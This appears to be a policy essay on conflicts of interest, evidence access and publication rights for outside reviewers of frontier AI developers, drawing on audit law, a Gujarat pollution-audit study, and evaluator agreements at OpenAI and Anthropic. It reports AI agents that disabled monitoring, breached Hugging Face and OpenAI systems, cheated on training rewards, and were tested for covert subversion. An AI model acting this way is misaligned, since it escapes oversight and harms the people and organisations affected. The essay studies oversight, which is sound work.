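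The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power over 70 percent of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. Managers seem to have reduced pollution where an honest report would probably have led to a severe penalty. An AI developer that faces no penalty for ignoring a bad review would have much less reason to change.

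The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they couldn't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers introduced it at every plant in the new system at once, so they had no random comparison. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineering colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. The new system cost around $1,300 per plant, against benefits that the researchers tentatively put at $7,300.

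According to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study, Gujarat's regulator approved changes to the scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so factories can't choose their own. J-PAL notes that the factories still pay for the audit, but the cost is fixed, so they can't negotiate it. Nobody ran an experiment on this version, but a drafter who can't fund reviews from elsewhere could sensibly start by preventing companies from choosing their reviewer or negotiating the fee.

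### What would work with few reviewers and few developers

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants. AI has far fewer. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialist nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20.

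Central payment works with any number of reviewers, and a fee fixed in advance does too, provided it covers the true cost of the work. An underpaid AI reviewer can skip tests, just as an underpaid pollution auditor can skip samples.

Random assignment is harder when few reviewers are qualified. With three, a developer has a one-in-three chance of drawing its favourite, and there may be only one left after those with conflicts are excluded. Reviewers also specialise, so a team that studies deception can't replace one that knows which laboratory steps matter in making a virus. But even with two reviewers, having an outside body choose and give its reasons prevents the developer from picking the more lenient one or dismissing the stricter one.

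A reviewer's assignment to an AI developer should probably last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest this for complex fields in which an auditor needs time to learn the client's affairs. Longer assignments also mean that fewer reviewers see a developer's secrets. A single term of two or three years, which the developer can neither renew nor shorten without cause, would give the reviewer time to learn without making her hope for an extension.

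Backchecks would suit the measurable part of an AI review very well. If the developer keeps a copy of the exact model, a second team can rerun a random fifth of the tests months later. Reviewers could then be paid for accuracy on those tests, but not for accuracy in their overall judgement of catastrophic risk, which nobody can check by measurement. Paying two teams to agree on that judgement would mostly teach them to guess what the other will say.

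A small field arguably needs these measures less, because a well-known reviewer has a reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets may produce better audits even when clients hire the auditors, but they add that recent American history is not very reassuring where regulators aren't watching. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

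### Who appoints and removes the reviewer

American law lets a listed company choose and pay its own financial auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron, moved the choice from managers to an audit committee of independent directors. If the company dismisses its auditor, it must disclose the dismissal within four business days, along with any recent disagreements about the accounts. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's version.

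A developer could easily adopt both rules, but the company would still choose its own reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can approve who reviews a risk report, is more independent because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Assignment entirely by an outside body is safer still, but that body may know less than the developer about which reviewer is competent, and somebody has to fund and supervise it. Without a statute, the developer can also refuse to admit the assigned reviewer.

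Rotation is a weaker remedy. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the partner who leads an audit to step aside after five years, but the firm can stay for decades. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favour of compulsory auditor rotation, which Congress did not adopt. The European Union generally makes listed companies change firms after ten years, though member states may allow longer. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, since a factory that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one. Rotation works best if someone other than the developer picks the successor, and even then the new reviewer spends her first months becoming familiar with the developer.

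### Fees

California allows developers to pay for their own reviews. SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results, according to the enacted text reproduced by GovBuddy, a website that tracks legislation. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay for an audit is not by itself a prohibited interest.

Suppose a developer offers an IVO $500,000 for a review and another $100,000 if the model passes. SB 813 rules this out. It does not rule out a flat $600,000 from a developer that everyone knows will hire someone else next year if the model fails. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about future work and continued access. A multi-year contract with the whole fee fixed at the start reduces the problem until the last year. (A promise to cover the reviewer's legal costs is also a financial tie,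 and a conflict check should count it.)

One common remedy is to limit the share of a reviewer's income that comes from any single client, typically to 10 or 15 percent in other fields. Brundage and colleagues doubt that reviewers of frontier AI could meet such a limit. Even a reviewer that earned the same amount from each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, and had no other clients, would get nearly 17 percent of its income from each. Taking on other clients would lower that share, but the additional work is often consulting, which creates its own conflicts of interest.

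Pooled funding would remove more of a reviewer's dependence on the company it reviews. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic money is unpredictable and too scarce for a system of this size. Brundage and colleagues list other options, including an industry-wide levy and payment by insurers, regulators or large business customers. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. Two of the paper's authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in that idea. The paper recommends no particular model and describes the evidence on alternatives as limited.

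The sums needed are small for the AI industry. A levy of 0.02 percent on combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $20 million, more than METR received in contributions in 2024. American financial regulation already has a similar levy. Listed companies pay most of the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that Sarbanes-Oxley created to register, inspect and discipline their auditors. They pay in proportion to their market value and can't withhold the money if they dislike the board.

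A voluntary pooled fund lacks that protection. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, bring together the fund's founding members and provide the initial money. If the developers also ran the fund, a reviewer who offended one of them could lose work with all of them. The fund would need a board the developers don't control and a rule against contributors leaving while their own models are under review.

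METR refused OpenAI's money for the Hugging Face investigation, which is the simplest way to handle the conflict of interest. If every reviewer did this, there would be only as much review as donors would fund. Donors can also create conflicts of interest. Someone who gives because she believes AI is extremely dangerous may be disappointed by a reviewer who keeps finding that it isn't, so a nonprofit should disclose its large donors as carefully as a consulting firm discloses its clients.

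### Other business, and the Accenture arrangement

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. Challenging Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act now bars auditors from selling several other services to listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems, and requires the company's audit committee to approve most of the rest.

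SEC rules also bar most direct business relationships between an auditor and its client. In 2004 an SEC administrative judge found that Ernst & Young had broken these rules by having a joint product and marketing arrangements with PeopleSoft, a software company it audited. The judge ordered the firm to give up about $1.7 million and barred it from accepting publicly listed companies as new audit clients for six months.

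Anthropic's first embedded evaluators work for a company in a similar position. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it and Accenture were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on the model. Four weeks later Accenture agreed to buy Faculty and take on its staff of about 400, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). The paid evaluation deal followed in September.

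Suppose, for illustration, that the evaluation is worth $5 million a year to Accenture and its Claude business is worth $500 million a year. If a harsh report cost Accenture only 2 percent of the Claude business, it would lose $10 million, twice the evaluation fee. A flat fee for the evaluation would not reduce that loss.

Accenture is in one respect less dependent on Anthropic than this suggests, because it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Losing one partner would therefore hurt it less than it would hurt a firm that sold only Claude. But both partnerships make money when businesses adopt frontier models, so Accenture would still have reason to avoid a finding that frightened customers away from the whole industry. Nothing published so far shows that Faculty's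 evaluators have softened a finding.

The American audit rules wouldn't apply, because Faculty isn't auditing Anthropic's accounts. AB 1405 probably wouldn't either, since it starts in 2029 and covers only audits of the controls needed to comply with state law. If it did apply, Accenture would have to show that the partnership would not reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Another clause, in the text CalMatters cites, bars auditors from evaluating anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. If an Accenture team had helped Anthropic build a monitoring system, the firm couldn't audit that system.

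A complete ban on other business would be the cleanest remedy, but it would exclude most large consulting firms, because nearly all of them sell AI services. Those firms have the staff and security arrangements that small nonprofits lack. Disclosure costs almost nothing but leaves the conflicting incentive in place.

A drafter who wants to use a firm that also sells the developer's products can at least require it to separate evaluation from sales. The firm should pay its evaluators from a separate budget, give none of them a bonus linked to sales of those products, and keep draft findings from its sales staff. The separation must also apply to senior executives, which may be difficult at Accenture because Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, was to become Accenture's chief technology officer under its takeover of Faculty.

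### Shares and future jobs

Many of the people best qualified to review a frontier model used to work for a company that builds one, and were paid partly in shares. A former employee with $3 million of stock would lose $300,000 if her report delayed a launch and the shares fell by 10%.

Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to hold direct equity in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They fear that excluding every shareholder would leave too few experts. Lead auditors would only have to disclose indirect holdings, since nearly anyone with a pension owns a small piece of Google through an index fund. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares at short notice. The best remedy then is recusal, meaning that the person takes no part in the review, although the review loses their knowledge of how the company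 really works.

A mandate should also ask about shares in competitors, whose owners may gain from a harsh report.

The prospect of a job with the audited company creates similar pressure. Earlier versions of California's AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a company within 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The legislature dropped the first ban and narrowed the second. The final text prohibits individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the company while taking part in its audit. It also prohibits an audit firm from assigning anyone who, in the preceding 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for, or participation in, the matter under audit.

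An evaluator who finishes her audit on Friday can therefore apply to the developer that evening and start work on Monday. She isn't allowed to discuss the job before the audit ends, but she may have wanted it throughout. Someone who left the developer's marketing department last month could join an audit of its safety controls, because the audit doesn't cover marketing.

AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their profession's standards instead of its own independence rules. Sarbanes-Oxley bars a firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year.

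This approach could solve a drafting problem in California, which refuses to enforce most contracts that prevent people from working in their profession. A clause forbidding an evaluator to join a developer might well be void there. Under the mandate, the review firm could instead lose the engagement if its lead evaluator joins the developer within a year. A drafter should still get local legal advice on that wording.

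Any cooling-off rule deters some good candidates, because developers can pay far more than nonprofits and evaluators may not want to rule out those jobs for a year. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in either direction between developers and auditors, but they accept exceptions if the auditor explains them publicly. For example, a developer's recent employee might work as a subcontractor on one narrow technical question while someone else leads and signs the audit.

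### Needing to be invited back

A reviewer who takes no money from a developer, owns none of its shares and doesn't want a job there can still need its permission to test the next model. In its pilot study, METR acknowledged the pressure this creates. Sarbanes-Oxley is little help here, because listed companies must have an audit and their auditors don't need permission to see the accounts.

For AI, the best remedy is to guarantee the reviewer access for a fixed period or a fixed number of releases, whatever the reviewer finds. Two reviewers with overlapping terms would also help, since the developer would find it harder to shut out both. Fixed access may leave a developer with a slow or careless reviewer for a while. The contract therefore needs a way to remove a reviewer for serious misconduct, with someone other than the developer deciding whether the misconduct occurred.

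### The rules side by side

AEF-1, the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND and six other organisations founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, it includes independence requirements and calls for disclosure of potential conflicts, including financial dependence. The evaluators wrote these rules for themselves, and because the standard is voluntary, nobody can use it to strike an evaluator off a register.

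| | US audit of listed companies | SB 813 (IVOs) | AB 1405 (AI auditors, from 2029) | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by the reviewed company | Allowed | Allowed at market rates | Allowed if reasonable | Want research on alternatives |
| Payment that depends on the result | Banned | Banned | No specific clause, but the ban on impairing interests would probably cover it | Oppose it |
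| Other business | Bans many services and most joint business | State must consider how the IVO manages conflicts | Bans relationships likely to impair independence, and review of one's own work | Want strict separation from consulting |
| Shares | Banned for the audit team | No specific clause | Banned if likely to impair independence | None held directly by lead auditors; disclosure by others |
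| Moving between jobs | One-year gap for certain senior posts | No specific clause | No job-seeking during the audit; 12-month limit on some former employees | Cooling-off in both directions |

The rules for financial audit are the strictest of the three American sets, and an overseer inspects auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an equivalent overseer for AI. California's agency can investigate complaints about AI auditors, but AB 1405 doesn't require it to carry out routine inspections like those of the accounting board. The Gujarat results suggest this is a serious gap, because backchecks may have produced much of the effect there.

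### The companies' case and the critics' case

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to a developer's own, which can, "where appropriate", confirm safety claims, contribute independent methods and supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum's member companies presumably want to decide for themselves when outside assessments are appropriate.

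Developers have a reasonable case for paying their own reviewers. Companies normally pay their own auditors, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited company did not hire the auditor. It also seems fair for the company creating a risk to pay for checking it, rather than charities or taxpayers. A direct contract is also quick. California has until January 2028 just to publish its criteria for IVOs, and a developer with a dangerous model this winter can't wait that long. Finally, the developer has to trust the reviewer with secrets worth billions of dollars, so it will want some say in choosing the reviewer.

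Critics reply that companies have said much the same in other industries, with poor results. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could become "rubber stamping", as they say financial auditing did before the 2008 crisis. Signatories of September's public letter asked for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent", which is hard to reconcile with a reviewer whose parent company sells the developer's product. Some critics have interests of their own. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably get more work if the paper's recommendations became policy.

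The critics are right that developers shouldn't choose their own reviewers, but the companies are mostly right that developers can pay for reviews. Gujarat's factories still pay for their audits, and a developer's payment is tolerable if someone else chooses the reviewer, the fee is fixed and a second team rechecks part of the work. If the developer also chooses the reviewer, as Anthropic did with Accenture, a favourable report deserves less weight, though an unfavourable one deserves more because the reviewer had something to lose by writing it.

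### A conflict check for a named reviewer

The questions below apply to the organisation, any parent company and the people who sign the report.

1. Who chose the reviewer, and can the developer end the engagement early without giving a reason?
2. Who pays, and did the parties fix the whole fee before work began? If any of it depends on the result, disregard a favourable conclusion.
3. What share of the reviewer's income comes from this developer, counting every service, donation and free computing credit? Above 15 percent, ask how the reviewer would survive losing it.
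4. Does the reviewer or its parent sell the developer's products, or sell other services to the developer? If so, is that business worth more than the review?
5. Does anyone on the team own shares or options in the developer or a rival? If the lead reviewer does, she should sell them or step aside.
6. Who on the team worked for the developer in the past year, and has anyone discussed a job there since the review began?
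7. Does the reviewer need the developer's permission to examine the next model?
8. Has anyone independent repeated a sample of the reviewer's tests?

Faculty's work at Anthropic raises concerns on the first, second and fourth questions, since Anthropic chose the firm, pays it and has a large joint business with its parent. METR's investigation for OpenAI does better on the second question because METR took no fee. However, OpenAI brought METR in, and METR will want access to OpenAI's future models. Answering the third, fifth and sixth questions usually requires asking the reviewer directly. A member of the AI Evaluator Forum should have answers ready, since the forum's standard calls for disclosing conflicts.

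## Access to evidence and the right to publish

A developer that can't dismiss a reviewer or cut her fee can still influence her report by choosing the evidence she sees or by editing what she writes.

Suppose a developer holds 10,000 records of its agents at work, and in 50 of them an agent switched off the system monitoring it. A reviewer who reads 300 records at random has about a 78 percent chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the developer picks the 300, her chance could be zero even if nobody meant to deceive her, because an engineer who searches only for familiar kinds of misbehaviour will miss the others. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside testing, but evidence that a developer selects will tend to reflect the developer's own blind spots.

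Editing can do as much damage. Suppose the reviewer writes that agents disabled monitoring on three nights in March and that nobody noticed for a week. The developer's lawyers remove the dates, the number of nights and the delay as confidential, leaving only the statement that monitoring had gaps. They could defend each cut on its own, but readers could not tell how serious the problem was.

### Eight clauses to negotiate

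The right-hand column gives the term a reviewer should ask for first.

| Clause | What the parties must settle | Opening request |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, dates and questions the review covers | The reviewer may follow a lead outside the scope, and her report lists the questions the developer excluded |
| Systems and records | What she can search herself and what she must request | Direct search, plus a way to check that any set the developer supplies is complete |
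| Staff interviews | Who picks the staff and who else is in the room | She picks, and they talk in private |
| Time | How long she has | The deadline moves back a day for each day that records arrive late |
| Redaction | What the developer may remove, and whether readers are told | A closed list of grounds, a visible mark at each cut, and a neutral person to settle disputes |
| Response period | How long the developer has to comment on a draft | 30 days, after which she may publish with the developer's reply attached |
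| Declining an opinion | Whether she may refuse to reach a conclusion | She may refuse and publish her reasons |
| Termination | What she keeps if the work ends early | She may publish finished findings and say who ended the review |

Developers have reasons to resist some of these terms. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff watch embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator from working inside two developers at once. A third person said that trade secrets can overlap with the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, a description of how a developer rewards its agents during training might explain why the agents cheat but also help a competitor build better ones.

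### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face breach described their working conditions, which show how these clauses work in practice. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research say they agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and began work on its premises that evening.

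The agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how the misbehaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. METR had wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either.

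Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said in The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging the incident's severity.

OpenAI originally invited the team for two days, then invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. For the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts on the final visit. They could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and stayed until ten each night. Cotra told the newspaper that their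 view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves.

A report based on the first two days would therefore have been wrong or thin on important points. OpenAI deserves credit for asking the team back, but it had no obligation to do so. A clause that extends the deadline when records arrive late would entitle the next team to that extra time.

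The team also found a good way to test whether the final set of transcripts was complete. They took 100 random messages from a separate record of what the agents had written to one another, then looked for the transcript in which each was sent. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. A reviewer can run this kind of check only if she has a second record that wasn't derived from the first, so the contract should entitle her to one.

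OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the engagement's scope and terms. It limited the authors to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Their private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some and marked the paraphrases. The first page states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. If the authors and OpenAI had been unable to agree on how to describe an important redaction, the authors could have used this statement to tell readers that one existed.

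METR and Redwood accepted weaker terms for another exercise that summer, a test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future.

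In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after serious incidents. This concern affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their findings and praise the company's openness.

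The footnote is unusually candid, but it doesn't identify which passages were softened. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the evaluators' own AEF-1 standard can't stop developers from using future access as leverage over current reviews. He is right that disclosure alone won't solve this, which strengthens the case for guaranteeing access in advance.

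### Apollo's agreement with OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo published the most detailed terms, which thezvi quotes at length. Six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models might covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. They will assess four claims:

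1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

An evaluator with only the finished model could test the second claim but would struggle with the first and third, which require records of training and internal use. Apollo Research argued in a post in its *All Science Papers* that testing a model's final version won't be enough to detect scheming. It wants third parties to examine checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), the rewards the model received, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

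Apollo will get much of this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, lists relevant code and datasets, training results with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query checkpoints. Access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if supplying it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

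That promise is hard to enforce because Apollo can't judge the reason for withholding a document it has never seen. American courts partly address this problem by normally requiring a party that withholds documents as legally privileged to describe them well enough for the other side to contest the decision. A review contract could require a similar list, so that the reviewer could at least report, for example, that OpenAI withheld 40 items about one training run and none about the others.

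Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will include its methods, conclusions and limitations, and the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms are better than those of the summer monitoring exercise, though Apollo may still have to publish an alarming conclusion without the evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

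OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo may suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer OpenAI had not selected therefore could not explain her doubts about a safety test to Apollo without OpenAI's involvement.

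### If OpenAI refuses an attestation

Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an approved engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring of internal agents failed for three nights in January, Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI doesn't formally attest to the failure, Apollo can't publish it without establishing it independently.

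| What happens | What Apollo may publish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI attests that monitoring failed | The failure, on the strength of the attestation |
| OpenAI refuses, but the system's logs show the gap | The failure, as established from the logs, subject to redaction of confidential details |
| OpenAI refuses, and Apollo finds no other evidence | That OpenAI declined to attest, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The engineer's account stays out |

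In the last case, Apollo could say it was unable to conclude that the models had never attempted subversion during internal use. The rule, as thezvi quotes it, leaves open how specifically Apollo can describe what OpenAI declined to attest to. "OpenAI declined to attest to the continuity of its monitoring in January" would alert a regulator, but "OpenAI declined one attestation" would not. A drafter who copies this rule should state that the reviewer may name the subject of a refusal.

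There is a decent argument for asking the company to formally attest to what an engineer has told the reviewer. The engineer may be repeating a rumour or describing a system he doesn't work on, and a formal statement commits the company to an answer that could later be shown to be false. But the request also reveals that someone has talked to the reviewer. If only five approved employees know about the monitoring system, OpenAI can probably guess who it was. The reviewer can reduce this risk by sending her requests in batches and mixing in facts she found in documents.

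### The three dismissals

OpenAI's staff already had a reason to be careful about what they told outsiders. On 8 October Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter urging the company to keep working openly with external evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said a manager had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

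Balesni wrote that someone told him in his exit call he had been speaking too much to third-party safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

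OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said it had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The full statement appears in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company did not say what the further breach was. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources, who described the allegation as sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

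The two accounts may both be partly true, because an employee whose job includes talking to METR can still tell METR something he shouldn't. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the question without seeing its evidence. The answer hardly changes the effect on the remaining staff. An engineer who has read that two colleagues lost their jobs after managers complained about their contacts with evaluators will probably say less in her own interview.

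A mandate can make it safer, for both employees and the developer, when employees speak to the reviewer. It should define in writing what employees may tell the reviewer and treat anything within that definition as authorised. If the developer disciplines someone who has spoken to the reviewer, it should give that person written reasons and send a copy to a committee of independent directors. The developer's secrets would remain protected because the reviewer is also bound by confidentiality.

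### METR, Transluce and Goodfire

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It will get samples of checkpoints, training records and alerts from that run, and can set its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less expansive than the assessment METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR had said in October that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". METR will do a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, if the two organisations agree on its scope.

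Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations intend to follow this assessment with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027.

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The work is probably useful, but it looks more like consulting than review, and a favourable finding from Goodfire shouldn't count as an independent opinion on OpenAI's safety.

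### The promise of "employee-like access"

In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator with access to Slack might find an argument about a failed safety test that she would not have known to ask about. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

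OpenAI's explanation is that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Korbak replied that "employee-like access" now looked like "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was happening after Altman had already made a public commitment, nobody had a good answer. Both men had recently lost their jobs at OpenAI, but the published terms support them on this point.

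OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. That is plausible, since the Accord requires only that an outsider assess the company's controls. Altman's promise was much broader. thezvi, who welcomes the agreements as a first step, points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An embedded evaluator is better placed to check this than anyone else outside the company.

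### Anthropic's terms for old and new evaluators

Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But according to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, though by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have shifted its position in talks with some evaluators. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

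Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship.

A new evaluator may well misread a result, but a right to comment is enough to correct such mistakes. A right of approval would also allow Anthropic to block a correct report. A new evaluator also has the most need to make a good impression. If a developer insists on a probationary period, the contract should end it after a fixed number of reports and let the evaluator disclose that the developer refused to approve one.

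OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. This was not the case in the summer monitoring exercise, so an evaluator should get these terms in writing.

### The evaluators' letter of September

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's public letter of 18 September, lists five conditions and now has more than 200 signatories. OpenAI's November agreements partly meet some of the conditions.

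| Condition in the letter | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the developer | Partly met. Apollo draws its own conclusions, but OpenAI can have supporting evidence removed. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| The developer embeds several organisations across a range of risks, and lets them report disagreements with each other and with employees | Partly met. There are four organisations, but all work on alignment and related safeguards. Apollo can't report an employee's dissent unless OpenAI attests to it or other evidence establishes it |
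| Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak freely to the board. Redaction is time-limited and protects only critical interests | Partly met. Apollo will publish its methods and explain the effect of redactions. OpenAI can redact "confidential information", which is a broader category. The reported terms include no direct line to the board |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Met in one respect. OpenAI may not withhold or redact something merely because it is unfavourable. No reported term guarantees another invitation |
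| Access matches that of highly privileged employees, with candid one-on-one talks with staff | Not met. OpenAI selects the models, records and staff contacts |

Anthropic's terms for established evaluators come closer to meeting the condition on editorial control, but its terms for new evaluators fail it outright. Its choice of Accenture also conflicts with the rule against other significant business.

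The letter has two weaknesses. It allows redaction to protect critical interests in intellectual property, and a developer's lawyers could fit most technical evidence under that heading unless someone other than the developer decides what is critical. It also protects evaluators from retaliation without mentioning the employees they interview, who are unlikely to speak candidly without the same protection.

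No one can enforce the letter, either. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed it in a personal capacity, and within two months Transluce had accepted much less access than the fifth condition requires. Apollo published a post on 8 November arguing that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access", according to a summary in Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. Eight days later, OpenAI announced its four-month pilot. Each organisation probably judged that limited access was better than none, and that if it held out, OpenAI would turn to someone else. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all refused to accept less than a stated minimum, but because they are competitors, they should take advice on competition law before planning this together.

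### Declining an opinion, and leaving early

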